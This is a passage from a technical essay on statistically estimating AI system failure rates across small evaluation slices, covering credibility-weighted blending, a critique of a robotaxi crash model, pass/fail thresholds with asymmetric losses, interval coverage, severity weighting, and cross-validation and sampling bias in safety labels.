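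This method sets which slices borrow data from which before using the robotaxi crash data, unlike the mixture models and caps used in clinical trials. That helps when a slice has little or no data, but only if the similarities between slices are relevant. Jang acknowledges that a network trained on human drivers' crashes could miss situations that are difficult only for automated cars, such as some construction zones.

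Phoenix and Austin have the highest similarity of any pair that Jang mentions (0.91), but Phoenix has the lowest crash rate in the data (2.90) and Austin has the highest (10.15). At the fitted σ of 0.38, the model predicts that their city effects will differ by only about 16%. Known characteristics could explain some of the gap, and the wrong mileage explains more, but Austin's rate is still about 50% higher than Phoenix's when calculated with the published miles.

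The fitted city effects are also too small to pass on much information. They range from −0.02 to 0.09 on the log scale, each with a standard deviation of about 0.44. The model instead attributes the differences between cities to six known characteristics, but four cities are too few to separate six effects. The data reduced each coefficient's standard deviation only from a prior value of 0.5 to between 0.34 and 0.47.

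### The software versions

Each software version also has its own effect, shared across cities, so the crash rate can change when the software does. The model adds a smaller effect for each combination of city and version, since an update could help in Phoenix but not in San Francisco. The model still treats versions as exchangeable, even though developers release them in a known order.

The data contain only three version labels, and two of them together account for about half a dozen crashes. The fitted effects, on a log scale, are 1.81 for the dominant version and −0.82 and −0.96 for the others, so the dominant version would crash 14 to 16 times as often per mile as the other two. A real difference that large is implausible. The likely cause is again the mileage, because a rare version looks very safe if the analyst assigns it too many miles.

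A label can also cover many updates. Jang says an insurer with crash and mileage data for each update could learn much more. Nearly all the crashes here fall under one label, so these data cannot show how well the method handles changes in software.

### Predicting a city without its data

To test whether similarity helps, Jang removed one city at a time, fitted each model to the other three, and calculated the probability that model gave to the removed city's crash count. The scores are logarithms of these probabilities, so closer to zero is better. The single-pool model gives all cities the same crash rate.

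| City left out | Single pool | Exchangeable cities | Learned similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | −17.0 | −6.6 | −7.0 |
| Phoenix | −86.9 | −5.8 | −6.0 |
| Los Angeles | −13.4 | −7.6 | −7.4 |
| Austin | −15.9 | −8.2 | −9.8 |
| Total | −133.2 | −28.2 | −30.2 |

The learned similarity does slightly worse than treating the cities as exchangeable, mostly because of Austin. Two simpler measures of similarity, one based on the known characteristics and the other only on human crash rates, score −30.2 and −29.6. Jang reports that the ranking of these models changes when the fitting procedure starts from different random numbers, so they are best treated as tied.

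The large gap in the table is between the single pool, which is complete pooling, and the other models. This gap shows that cities differ, but not that Austin's blended rate is better than a rate estimated from Austin's data alone. The table has no model without pooling, which would give each city a separate rate, so it doesn't support Jang's conclusion that partial pooling "decisively outperforms no pooling". This test couldn't include such a model, because separate rates give no prediction for a city whose data are missing.

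Much of the gap also comes from the width of the predicted ranges. The other three cities average 7.4 crashes per million miles, so the single pool predicts about 345 crashes in Phoenix, give or take about 20, but the actual number was 134. The other models allow for a new city to be unusual, so their predicted ranges are much wider and they are penalized far less when the central estimate is wrong.

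The mileage error also makes the single pool look worse. Predicting each city's crashes from the average rate of the other three, with Jang's mileage, gives a total score of about −134, close to the printed −133.2. The same calculation with the published miles for July to March gives about −43. The other models' scores would change too, and would probably still be better, but most of the single pool's deficit comes from how Jang divided the miles.

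### How many cities the comparison needs

Jang attributes the tie to having only four cities and tested this explanation with simulations. The first set drew city effects that followed the learned similarities, 2,000 times at each crash volume. With 648 crashes, the learned model's median advantage over the exchangeable one was about 1.65 points on the same logarithmic scale, but in roughly a quarter of the simulations it had no advantage. More crashes would not solve this, because the main source of noise is which four city effects are drawn.

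The second simulation kept 40 crashes per city and added invented cities with a similar pattern of resemblances. With about twelve cities, a single test had an 80% chance of favoring the learned similarity over the simpler measure based on known characteristics. When Jang simulated independent city effects instead, the test favored the learned similarity no more often than chance.

These simulations show how much data an evaluator would need to detect the advantage if it exists. They aren't evidence that it does, because Jang built the learned similarities into the simulated crashes. In the real data, the learned model was about 2 points behind the exchangeable one, which is equally compatible with a small advantage hidden by noise and with no advantage.

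A real test with twelve cities may soon be possible. Jang found Waymo crashes in nine further cities, including Atlanta, Dallas and Miami, but excluded them because their coverage or mileage was inadequate. Waymo's latest list gives mileage for only one of these, Atlanta, where its cars had driven 8.6 million miles through June 2026.

### Predictions for new cities

Jang's final application predicts crash rates for Miami, Denver and Boston before using any crash data from those cities. The median predictions, which range from 0.68 to 1.18, are strangely low, since every city in the data has a rate of at least 2.90. Denver is supposedly most similar to Austin and Phoenix, but its predicted rate is about a third of Phoenix's.

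This is because the printed formula for a new city adds the general level, the known characteristics and the city effect but omits the version effect. The fitted general level is 0.02, which by itself corresponds to 1.02 crashes per million miles. The dominant version's effect of 1.81 multiplies that by e^1.81, or about 6.1. The last column of the table multiplies Jang's medians by this factor. This is only a rough correction, because the parts of the model have correlated errors.

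| New city | Most similar city | Printed median | Printed 95% interval | Median × 6.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miami | San Francisco | 0.68 | 0.05–11.3 | 4.2 |
| Denver | Austin | 0.98 | 0.20–3.9 | 6.0 |
| Boston | San Francisco | 1.18 | 0.14–8.3 | 7.2 |

With the version effect included, all three predictions fall within the range of the existing cities. Leaving it out amounts to assuming an average of the three versions, because their effects nearly cancel out. But two of those versions have very low estimated rates based on about half a dozen crashes, and a new city would probably run the version named in nearly all the crash reports. Leaving it out probably also makes the intervals too wide, because errors in the general level and the version effect largely offset each other when both are in the formula.

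Jang presents the Boston figure as an example of what an insurer could submit to a regulator for rate approval. An insurer that used it would expect about a sixth as many crashes as the model predicts with its version effect.

The omission also affects how the estimate changes as Boston's own data come in. Jang considers a first million miles with zero, one or three crashes, and treats three as a bad result that raises Boston's estimate from 1.18 to 2.19. But three crashes per million miles is about the rate in Phoenix, the best of the four cities. If Boston's true rate were 7.2, the chance of three or fewer crashes in the first million miles would be only about 7%. An insurer relying on the printed prediction would then mistake an ordinary start for a dangerous one.

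## Intervals and pass/fail decisions

The insurer in Boston needed to know whether three crashes in a million miles were a bad sign, which is a different question from what the crash rate is. Safety estimates are often used for yes-or-no decisions like this. A developer might release a system for medical questions in Swahili only if its failure rate on them is below some limit. Blended rates have the smallest average squared error, but they aren't necessarily the best basis for such a decision.

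Suppose the limit is 2.5%, and the evaluator flags any slice above it for more testing before release. Using the direct estimates, the evaluator flags the coding agent (3.00%) and Swahili general (4.00%). Using the blended rates, the evaluator flags only the coding agent (2.58%), because blending lowers Swahili general to 2.38%.

### Why blended rates rarely cross a limit

Blended rates are less spread out than the true rates. If the true rates have variance *a*, the direct estimates for slices with credibility weight Z have variance *a*/Z, because sampling error adds to the real differences. Blending multiplies each slice's distance from the mean by Z and the variance by Z², so the blended rates have variance Z*a*. For slices of 100 cases, Z is 0.29, and the standard deviation is 0.72 percentage points for the true rates, 1.34 for the direct estimates and 0.39 for the blended rates.

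Among 100 slices of that size, with normally distributed true rates and sampling errors, about 14 would have true rates above 2.5%. The direct estimates would put 28 above the limit, and the blended rates only two. Each blended rate is the best single guess for its slice, but counting the blended rates above the limit gives a very poor guess of how many slices are unsafe.

Calculating each slice's chance of exceeding the limit is more useful. If the model is right, the true rate varies around the blended rate with variance *a*(1 − Z). For the Swahili general slice, this gives a typical error of 0.61 points. The limit is 0.12 points above the blended rate, or 0.2 typical errors, so under a normal distribution the true rate has a 42% chance of exceeding it.

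| Slice | Own rate | Blended rate | Typical error (points) | Chance of exceeding 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English general | 1.00% | 1.04% | 0.17 | under 0.1% |
| English medical | 1.50% | 1.54% | 0.32 | 0.1% |
| Spanish general | 1.20% | 1.30% | 0.32 | under 0.1% |
| Coding agent | 3.00% | 2.58% | 0.41 | 58% |
| Swahili general | 4.00% | 2.38% | 0.61 | 42% |
| Swahili medical | 0.00% | 1.48% | 0.67 | 6% |

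The coding agent and Swahili general have fairly similar chances of exceeding the limit, although their blended rates fall on opposite sides of it. Swahili medical's 6% chance of exceeding the limit is based mostly on data from the other slices, and it depends on treating Swahili medical as exchangeable with them. Its own forty cases are compatible with failure rates up to about 7.2%. With the regression complement, which gives the Swahili slices their own level, its blended rate was 2.35% and its chance of exceeding the limit would be about 41%.

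### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

If a slice's true rate is normally distributed around its blended rate, flagging the slice when the blended rate exceeds the limit is the same as flagging it when the true rate has more than a 50% chance of exceeding the limit. That makes sense only if missing a dangerous slice is as bad as flagging a safe one, and in safety work a miss is usually much worse.

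Suppose the loss from a miss is ten times the loss from a false alarm, and let p be the probability that the slice exceeds the limit. In units of one false alarm, passing the slice has an expected loss of 10p, and flagging it has an expected loss of 1 − p. Flagging has the lower expected loss when 10p > 1 − p, or p > 1/11 (about 9.1%). Gu and Koenker (2020) derive the same rule in *Invidious Comparisons* for selecting the best or worst members of a group, with a threshold of λ/(1 + λ), where λ is the loss from a false alarm divided by the loss from a miss.

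The evaluator should now flag Swahili general as well as the coding agent. This conclusion is fairly robust, because the chance for Swahili general stays above the threshold over the plausible range for K, from 17% at K = 546 to 77% at K = 56.

The decision on the Swahili medical slice is closer. The same range of K gives it a chance between 3% and 10%. The normal approximation also ignores the skew in small failure rates. Using a beta distribution instead raises the chance from 6% to 8% or 9%, depending on whether K is 326 or 246. The threshold is 9.1%, so such small changes in the model could decide whether the slice passes.

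The same asymmetry can apply to the estimate itself. Squared error penalises estimates that are one point too low and one point too high equally. If each point of underestimation is weighted ten times as heavily as a point of overestimation, the best estimate is the value that has a 10/11 chance of exceeding the true rate. This is 3.2% for Swahili general and 2.4% for Swahili medical. Comparing these figures with the limit gives the same decisions as the 1/11 threshold.

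### Estimates that restore the spread

Blended rates are spread too narrowly, and statisticians have also tried to correct this directly. Shen and Louis (1998), in *Triple‐goal estimates in two‐stage hierarchical models*, point out that the usual Bayesian estimates minimize expected squared error but can poorly reflect the distribution of the true values or their order. Lee, Che and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Estimation of Site-Specific Effects and their Distribution in Multisite Trials*, compare two remedies, constrained Bayes and triple-goal estimates, in simulations of educational experiments.

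Constrained Bayes stretches the blended rates away from their mean until their spread matches the estimated spread of the true rates. When all slices have the same size, this replaces the weight Z with √Z. For slices of 100 cases, the weight rises from 0.29 to 0.54. The mean squared error increases by 30% but is still less than half that of the direct estimates.

The next table shows the results of applying four rules to the 100 imagined slices, 14 of which exceed the limit. The last column is the number of false alarms plus ten times the number of misses, calculated from unrounded values.

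| Rule | Equivalent cut-off for the blended rate | Slices flagged | Flagged correctly | Missed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended rate above 2.5% | 2.50% | 2 | 1 | 13 | 127 |
| Constrained Bayes above 2.5% | 2.14% | 14 | 6 | 8 | 93 |
| Own rate above 2.5% | 1.95% | 28 | 9 | 5 | 72 |
| Chance above 1/11 | 1.69% | 53 | 12 | 2 | 61 |

Constrained Bayes flags the right number of slices, but fewer than half of those it flags should be flagged. With these losses for wrong decisions, it does worse than flagging every slice, which would give a loss of 86. Comparing blended rates with the limit does worse still, and worse than comparing raw rates with it. The last rule flags more than half the slices, including a few with blended rates just below the average, because a hundred cases are too few to rule out a serious problem without risking a large loss.

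All four rules rank the slices in the same order and differ only in where they set the cut-off. Gu and Koenker prove that this is always so when every estimate is equally precise. An evaluator with slices of equal size can therefore keep the blended rates and lower the cut-off.

Slices of different sizes are harder to handle. The triple-goal method first estimates the distribution of the true rates and the most likely order of the slices, then gives each slice the value that matches its place in that order. With six slices, the top slice gets the value that one twelfth of the distribution lies above, the next gets the value that three twelfths lie above, and so on.

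| Slice | Blended | Constrained Bayes | Triple-goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| English general | 1.04% | 0.88% | 0.89% |
| English medical | 1.54% | 1.50% | 1.75% |
| Spanish general | 1.30% | 1.20% | 1.15% |
| Coding agent | 2.58% | 2.78% | 2.85% |
| Swahili general | 2.38% | 2.54% | 2.26% |
| Swahili medical | 1.48% | 1.42% | 1.42% |

Both methods move English general below its own rate of 1.00%, although 4,000 cases support that rate and blending had barely changed it. Constrained Bayes uses one stretching factor for every slice, so it overcorrects the large ones. Triple-goal estimates put only one slice above 2.5%, close to the expected 1.06 (the sum of the chances in the earlier table), but they lower Swahili general. These estimates suit a chart of how failure rates vary across a system's use, but they are a poor guide to whether a particular slice should pass.

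Paddock, Ridgeway and colleagues (2006), in *Flexible Distributions for Triple-Goal Estimates in Two-Stage Hierarchical Models*, accept that no single set of estimates can be best for individual values, ranks and the distribution all at once, but argue that one set that does well on all three is easier to communicate and more credible. Lee and colleagues found that the success of each method depends largely on how much information the data contain, both within and between sites. They also warn that even the best method may do badly when data are scarce, as they are with six slices, two of them very thin.

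### Finding the worst slices

Sometimes the evaluator has no set limit and wants to know which slices are worst, perhaps because there is only enough money to investigate a tenth of them. *Loss Function Based Ranking in Two-Stage, Hierarchical Models* distinguishes this goal from ranking everything well. If the evaluator only needs to identify the worst tenth, it makes sense to choose the ranking that minimises errors about which slices belong in it.

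Gu and Koenker show how hard this is using units whose true quality and measurement errors are normally distributed with equal variance. About 53% of the units selected for the top tenth don't belong there, even if the person selecting them knows both distributions exactly. In credibility terms, these units are slices with exactly K cases, or 246 in the example. If the variance of true quality is five times that of the errors, which would take about 1,230 cases per slice, the share falls to 30%, and most of the wrongly selected units are close to the boundary.

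When precision varies, the order of the slices also depends on which failure rates concern the evaluator. The coding agent has a higher blended rate than Swahili general and a higher chance of exceeding 2.5%. Each has about a 15% chance of exceeding 3%. Swahili general has a 3.2% chance of exceeding 3.5%, compared with 1.3% for the coding agent, whose rate is known much more precisely because it has five times as many cases. An evaluator worried about extreme failure rates should look at Swahili general first.

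Ranking slices by how likely they are to be worse than average can therefore miss many of the worst ones. In an example from Gu and Koenker, 5% of units have a very large effect, 10% have a small positive effect and the rest have a negative effect. Ranking by the chance of any positive effect found 39% of the units with the very large effect, while ranking by the chance of being in the top 5% found 69%. The first ranking favoured units with small but precisely measured effects.

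### What a 95% interval promises

An interval around a blended rate gives more information than a pass/fail result, but "95% interval" can mean different things. The usual one is the blended rate plus or minus 1.96 typical errors. For the Swahili general slice, it runs from 1.2% to 3.6%, which is about half as wide as the interval from the slice's own data when both use the pooled variance.

These intervals should contain the true rate 95% of the time on average across slices. They could always contain it for 95 slices out of 100 and never for the other five, and the average would still be 95%. Hoff (2022) explains in *Coverage Properties of Empirical Bayes Intervals* that coverage is above 95% for groups near the average but can approach zero for those far from it, which are "likely the groups of highest concern".

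Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller (2020), in *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals*, show that even average coverage can fall below the nominal level. The usual interval assumes that the true rates follow a normal distribution. If they don't, average coverage can be as low as 74%, and the risk is greatest where blending is strongest. As a rule of thumb, the loss is under five percentage points when the credibility weight is at least 0.3. Swahili general is just below that threshold, at 0.29. For slices as thin as Swahili medical, with a weight of 0.14, average coverage could drop to about 87%.

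Their robust interval corrects this. Blending biases a slice's estimate by (1 − Z) times the slice's distance from the complement. The bias for any single slice is unknown, but *a* indicates the average squared bias. The method widens the intervals until average coverage reaches 95% under the worst distribution of biases with that average, typically one where a few slices have large biases and the rest have none. For Swahili general, the interval becomes 0.6% to 4.2%.

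The recommended version also uses the distribution's kurtosis, a measure of how common extreme values are. If the true rates are normally distributed and the weight is at least 0.1, this version is at most about 11% longer than the usual interval. But six slices are far too few to estimate kurtosis, and the guarantee holds only as the number of units becomes large. Armstrong and colleagues ran their simulations with at least 100 units. Average coverage stayed at about 92% or higher with normal errors but fell to about 88% when each unit had only ten observations with skewed errors. Estimates of rare failure rates in thin slices have similarly skewed errors.

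The next table shows how often each interval would contain Swahili general's true rate, for several possible values of that rate. It uses exact probabilities for 100 cases and keeps the complement and K fixed.

| True rate | Usual blended interval | Robust interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1.72% | 99% | over 99% |
| 2.5% | 92% | over 99% |
| 4% | 21% | 57% |
| 6% | under 1% | 4% |

The robust interval achieves its stated coverage on average across slices, but it would still nearly always miss the true rate of a slice that fails 6% of the time. Armstrong and colleagues defend average coverage by arguing that anyone who uses shrinkage has already chosen good performance for the group over protection for each member. They also find that the units whose intervals miss too often are largely the ones whose point estimates shrinkage makes worse. This is a fair argument that using shrinkage and accepting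 average coverage are consistent, but an evaluator who must approve a single slice may reject both.

An evaluator who knows which slices are likely to be unusual can partly remedy this. If the model includes language as a covariate, the robust method controls average coverage within each language as well as overall. This requires enough slices in each language, and the example has only two in Swahili.

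### Keeping coverage in every slice

A 95% interval computed from a slice's data alone has 95% coverage whatever the other slices are like. Building on John Pratt's work from the 1960s, Yu and Hoff (2016) showed in *Adaptive multigroup confidence intervals with constant coverage* how to borrow information from other groups and keep that coverage.

A 95% interval contains every rate that a test with a 5% error rate does not reject. The usual test splits the 5% equally, rejecting a candidate rate if the observed result is among the lowest 2.5% or the highest 2.5% of results that rate would produce. The split can vary by candidate while the total stays at 5%, and Yu and Hoff choose it using the other groups' data. For a candidate far above the complement, they put almost all of the 5% on low results. If the other groups are a good guide, the evaluator will see a low result, so the test rejects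 that candidate more easily and the interval becomes shorter.

A bad guess about the slice makes its interval longer but doesn't reduce its coverage. In an example from Yu and Hoff, a group whose result exactly equals the complement gets an interval 84% of the usual width, but groups with results far from the complement get wider intervals than usual. Pratt's work implies that, with known sampling variance, no method with 95% coverage in every group can shorten the intervals by more than about 15% on average.

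For Swahili general, the four kinds of interval compare as follows. All of them use the pooled variance.

| Interval | Range | Width (points) | What has 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own data only | 1.8% to 6.2% | 4.4 | This slice |
| Yu and Hoff | 1.7% to 5.9% | 4.1 | This slice |
| Robust blended | 0.6% to 4.2% | 3.6 | The average over slices |
| Usual blended | 1.2% to 3.6% | 2.4 | The average, if true rates are normal |

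Keeping coverage in this slice makes the interval 1.7 points wider than the usual blended interval. Robust intervals can still be far shorter than unblended ones. When Armstrong and colleagues estimated how American neighbourhoods affect children's later incomes, the robust intervals were only 12% to 25% as long. Hoff reports a smaller gain from a survey of radon, a radioactive gas, in Minnesota homes. The usual intervals for 82 counties were on average 30% wider than intervals that borrow but keep coverage in every county. This gain exceeds Pratt's limit because the sampling variance was unknown, and some counties had only two homes from which to estimate it.

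The pooled variance makes the upper rows of the table look better than they are. If the true failure rate for Swahili general is 6%, its results vary more than the pooled variance implies. An exact interval for four failures in 100 extends from 1.1% to 9.9%.

Borrowing from other slices cannot lower the upper end of the interval for Swahili medical without losing 95% coverage there. Forty cases without a failure are compatible with failure rates up to 7.2%. If the true rate were one of these, a method that excluded it after such a sample would miss it too often to have 95% coverage. The interval must therefore reach at least 7.2%, however safe the other slices are, but the usual blended interval stops at 2.8%.

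On language-model benchmarks, Fogliato and colleagues found that blended intervals were about 20% narrower than direct ones and mostly had coverage of 90% or more. But these figures are also averages over subgroups.

### Severity

So far every failure has counted the same, whether a coding agent ignores a formatting instruction or deletes a customer's database. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on the share of cases with a binary outcome, such as harmful or harmless. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those justified the levels with prior research, industry standards or usage policies.

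Yu and colleagues recommend measuring risk as severity multiplied by likelihood, as safety engineers do, and adjusting for how common each kind of prompt is in real use. They show that two systems with similar benchmark scores can differ in risk by a factor of about ten when measured this way.

An evaluator could apply this by giving each case a harm score and blending the average scores, but rare severe failures make those averages very noisy. Suppose 5% of failures are severe and count 100 times as much as the others. One severe failure would then dominate the average of whichever slice it occurred in. If slices differ proportionally as much in average harm as in failure rate, K rises from 246 cases to about 3,500. Even English general's own record would get a weight of only about 0.53, and the coding agent's weight would fall from 0.67 to 0.13.

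Blending severe failures separately keeps them visible, but they are so rare that K would be about 4,900, again assuming the same proportional differences. The estimate for most slices would then be close to the overall rate of severe failures. That rate is a weak basis for approving a coding agent, which can cause kinds of damage that a chatbot cannot.

Severity can instead be included in the decision by setting how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If failures on medical questions are especially harmful, missing a dangerous medical slice might be fifty times as bad as a false alarm. The threshold for flagging a slice is then 1/51, or about 2%, so Swahili medical's 6% chance is enough to flag it. Under the normal approximation, the decision for this slice changes once a miss is about 15 times as bad as a false alarm, so people who disagree about the exact ratio may still agree on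 what to do. The ratio is a judgment about harm, and someone responsible for the release should set it before seeing the results.

### What to report

One option is to publish only the blended rates. They are the most accurate single figures if the model is right, and they keep readers from taking the 0% for Swahili medical at face value. Publishing one figure per slice also prevents people from quoting whichever of several figures suits them.

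Readers cannot tell from a blended rate of 1.48% alone that it is based on forty cases and that 86% of the weight is on the complement. Someone who thinks Swahili medical cases resemble Swahili general cases more than English general ones cannot recalculate the rate with a different complement. Writing "1.48% (0 failures in 40 cases, Z = 0.14)" solves both problems and takes little more space. Some readers will still focus on the zero, but they can see from the weight beside it how little it means.

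For severe harms, there is a good case for ignoring the blended estimate and requiring the upper bound from the slice's own data to be below the limit. This bound doesn't assume that slices are similar, so it is as valid for an unusual slice as for a typical one. With a limit of 2.5% and one-sided 95% bounds, English general, English medical and Spanish general would pass, while the coding agent and both Swahili slices would fail.

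This protection requires a large test set. With only forty cases, even a system that never fails cannot pass at this limit. Swahili medical would need 119 cases without a failure, and a slice with a true failure rate of 0.5%, a fifth of the limit, would manage that only 55% of the time. If failing means that Swahili speakers get no medical answers, they lose access because someone else made the test set too small. The expense of grading another hundred or so Swahili cases would usually be small compared with the harm of wrongly passing or failing the slice.

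## Checking the blend against data

The typical error of 0.61 points for Swahili general came from the same model that produced its blended rate of 2.38%. If that model is wrong, both numbers may be wrong, so an evaluator needs other evidence to tell whether blending helped. The evaluator can't observe the true rates. Comparing the blended rates with the direct estimates from the same cases doesn't help either, because the direct estimates would always appear more accurate when measured against themselves.

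### Holding out part of each slice

Cross-validation avoids this problem by splitting the data. The evaluator divides each slice's graded cases at random into, say, five equal parts and sets one part aside. The evaluator then computes the candidate estimate, such as a blended rate, from the other four parts and compares it with the failure rate in the part set aside. Each part takes a turn. If e is the candidate's estimate and h is the held-out rate, the simplest score for a slice is

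naive score = average of (e − h)² over the five parts.

Lower scores are better. The method works for any kind of estimate, so an evaluator can compare a direct estimate, a blend and a regression on one scale.

The naive score is too high because the held-out rate is noisy. Let v be the variance of the direct estimate from all of a slice's cases. The held-out rate uses only a fifth of those cases, so its variance is 5v, which adds to every candidate's score. For Swahili medical, v is 3.2 squared percentage points, so noise adds about 16 to a score meant to measure squared errors of 4 or less.

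This bias has two sources, and Dong and Li (2026), in *Design-Based Cross-Validation for Comparing Small Area Estimators*, remove the one that comes from the random split. The held-out rates scatter around the slice's own overall rate, so the evaluator can measure that scatter and subtract it. The split also makes e and h move in opposite directions, since a part with unusually many failures leaves fewer in the other four. Correcting for both gives

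adjusted score = naive score − variance of h + 2 × covariance of e and h,

where the variance and covariance are across the five parts.

The remaining bias comes from the error in the sample as a whole. If the forty cases contain too few failures, the five parts do too, on average, and we can't detect this by splitting them differently. For a blend with weight Z on the slice's own rate, this bias is v(1 − 2Z). The adjusted score is too low by v for the direct estimate (Z = 1) and too high by v for the complement alone (Z = 0), so it favours estimates close to the slice's own rate.

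Kawano and colleagues correct this as well, in the paper that contains the leaderboard study. Their debiased score subtracts v from the adjusted score and adds twice the covariance between the candidate and the direct estimate. For a simple blend, that covariance is Zv. The table shows each score's expected average over slices of 40 cases, in squared percentage points, with *a* and s² at their estimated values, Z fixed at 0.14 and the complement at 1.72%.

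| Estimate | Actual squared error | Naive score | Adjusted score | Debiased score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 4.0 | 19.9 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| Blended | 0.5 | 16.4 | 2.8 | 0.5 |

The naive score adds the same 16 to both estimates, so it ranks them correctly but makes both look far worse than they are. The adjusted score ranks them in the wrong order.

Dong and Li guard against the remaining bias by calling a comparison inconclusive unless the two adjusted scores differ by more than 2√[2v(v₁ + v₂)], where v₁ and v₂ are the variances of the two estimates. For the slices in the table, this limit is 9.6 and the scores differ by 2.0, so the evaluator would draw no conclusion. The limit works better with more data. In 50 simulated surveys of literacy in Zambia's ten provinces, with about 1,500 households in each province, the adjusted score always detected a model that pulled the provinces too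 strongly towards the average, but it never separated two reasonable models whose errors were nearly equal.

Sometimes an evaluator has only a published table of rates and standard errors, with no individual cases to hold out. Kawano, Parker and Li (2026) study a method that splits the rates themselves in *On Data Thinning for Model Validation in Small Area Estimation*. For a training share ε, the evaluator draws a random number with mean ε times the slice's rate and variance ε(1 − ε)v, where v is the squared standard error. The evaluator fits the model to this number and tests it on what is left after subtracting the number from the rate. The two pieces are independent if the sampling errors are normal and v is correct. A small ε favours estimates that blend heavily, while an ε close to 1 leaves a very noisy test piece. Rare failures in small slices break both conditions for independence,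 because their errors are skewed and the usual formula gives v = 0 for a slice without failures.

### A test on rated conversations

Kawano and colleagues tested the debiased score on conversations for which they knew every outcome. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) contains 68,371 language model responses from 8,011 conversations with 1,500 participants. Participants rated each response they received from 1 to 100. Each opening prompt went to up to four models. The participant rated the responses and continued with one model, which then gave two responses per turn to rate and choose between. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), the 21 models were at the frontier in 2023, so the ratings are weak evidence about current systems, but they can still be used to test a statistical method.

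The study treated the dataset as the traffic of one service. Crossing the 21 models with three types of conversation gave 63 slices of 423 to 1,809 responses each. The simulated evaluator saw a random 10% of the ratings (6,837, or about 108 per slice). For every response, the evaluator also had a rating predicted by an automatic judge, GPT-5-nano. The judge's predictions correlated only 0.40 with individual ratings, but 0.93 with the slices' average ratings.

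The table compares seven candidates. The corrected estimates adjust each slice's direct estimate for the judge's predictions, and the blended ones also use slice averages of those predictions in the complement. "Content" adds the response's length, whether it answered the opening prompt and whether the participant chose it. "Categories" gives each of the 21 models its own level. The score and the interval width come from one sample, while the true error is a root mean squared error over 100 samples. All figures are in rating points.

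| Estimate | Debiased score | Width of 95% interval | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.90 | 10.5 | 2.51 |
| Corrected, judge | 2.75 | 10.0 | 2.42 |
| Corrected, judge and content | 2.39 | 8.9 | 2.15 |
| Blended, judge | 2.43 | 9.0 | 2.25 |
| Blended, judge and content | 1.09 | 5.6 | 1.53 |
| Blended with categories, judge | 2.07 | 8.6 | 1.94 |
| Blended with categories, judge and content | 1.72 | 7.6 | 1.72 |

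The score ranked all seven correctly. It also showed that categories helped when the judge was the only source of information and hurt when content was available, which would have been hard for an evaluator to guess. But in this sample it put the winner's error at 1.09 points, almost 30% below the true long-run error of 1.53.

Part of the winner's advantage may also be hard to reproduce. Participants gave the responses they chose an average of 81.7 points and the others 54.1, so their choices strongly predict satisfaction. Most deployed systems give one answer at a time and have no record of such choices.

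The result from one sample could have been luck, so the study repeated the exercise 100 times and compared four ways of choosing an estimate, each using the same total number of ratings. In the two splits, the evaluator fits the candidates on one independent sample, scores them on another, and refits the best one on both. Rank correlation measures how well each method ordered the seven candidates, where 1 is a perfect order.

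| Method | True error of the chosen estimate | Rank correlation | Reported error ÷ true error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debiased cross-validation | 1.54 | 0.89 | 1.07 |
| Naive cross-validation | 1.53 | 0.88 | 4.00 |
| 50/50 split | 1.56 | 0.78 | 2.59 |
| 80/20 split | 1.68 | 0.62 | 3.54 |

Choosing by naive cross-validation worked just as well as choosing by the debiased version, as the earlier algebra would suggest, but the naive version greatly overstated the error. A fifth of a slice's sample gives an average rating with a standard error of nearly 6 points, so an estimate accurate to 1.5 points appears to be off by about 6. An evaluator who believed that figure might pay for thousands of unnecessary labels or give up on blending. With a 20% sample, the debiased score was 1.11 times the true error and the naive score was 3.67 times. Dong and Li's adjusted score, with its cautious limit, did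 not rank any pair of candidates.

### Why sampling comes first

Cross-validation treats the held-out cases as a fair sample of the slice. If they aren't, they have the same bias as the rest of the data, and an estimate that reproduces that bias scores well.

Kawano and colleagues demonstrated this with a biased sample from PRISM. They made responses that participants had rejected about twice as likely to be drawn as chosen ones, then computed each slice's average as if the sample were random. The averages stayed too low as the sample grew, and coverage of the 95% intervals fell well below 95%.

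The published figures allow a rough estimate of the bias. PRISM has 27,172 user messages, each followed by one choice, so participants chose about 40% of the responses. In the biased sample that share would fall to about 26%, which would lower the average rating by about 3.7 points, more than the direct estimate's typical error in a fair 10% sample. With a biased 10% sample, an interval of the usual width would contain the true average about two thirds of the time. With a biased 20% sample, the interval is narrower and would contain it only about 40% of the time.

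Blending doesn't correct this bias, because the other slices, and therefore their mean, have the same bias. It narrows the interval around a value that is still too low. The automatic judge couldn't have corrected it either, because its predictions differed by only about 5 points between chosen and rejected responses, while the participants' ratings differed by about 28. An evaluator who knew which responses participants had chosen could reweight the sample, but evaluators rarely know why some conversations reached a grader and others did not.

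*Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues, 2026) reviews an exact formula for this kind of error, published by Xiao-Li Meng in 2018:

error of the sample average = r × √[(1 − f)/f] × σ.

Here f is the share of all cases in the sample, σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, and r is the correlation between a case's outcome and whether it is in the sample. Random sampling keeps r close to zero. In the biased PRISM sample, the absolute value of r was about 0.029 when f was 5%. The formula implies that these roughly 3,400 ratings estimate the overall average no better than about 63 randomly chosen ones.

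Most AI safety labels come from sources with this kind of unknown selection. Users report some bad answers, automatic filters flag others, and testers known as red teams write prompts meant to make the system misbehave. Suppose the true failure rate is 1% in English and 4% in Swahili. Suppose also that a failed conversation is ten times as likely as any other to reach a grader in English, but only twice as likely in Swahili, perhaps because the reporting form is in English. The graded cases would then show failure rates of 9.2% in English and 7.7% in Swahili. Swahili would look safer than English even though it is more dangerous, and no choice of Z would correct the order.

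Red-team findings and user reports still help evaluators discover what can go wrong, and they can help them decide where to sample more heavily. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest does something similar with posts that break its rules. Each day, Pinterest draws a random sample in which a post is more likely to be selected if it has more views or a higher risk score from an automatic model. Every post has a known, nonzero chance of selection, so Pinterest can weight each sampled post by the inverse of that chance.

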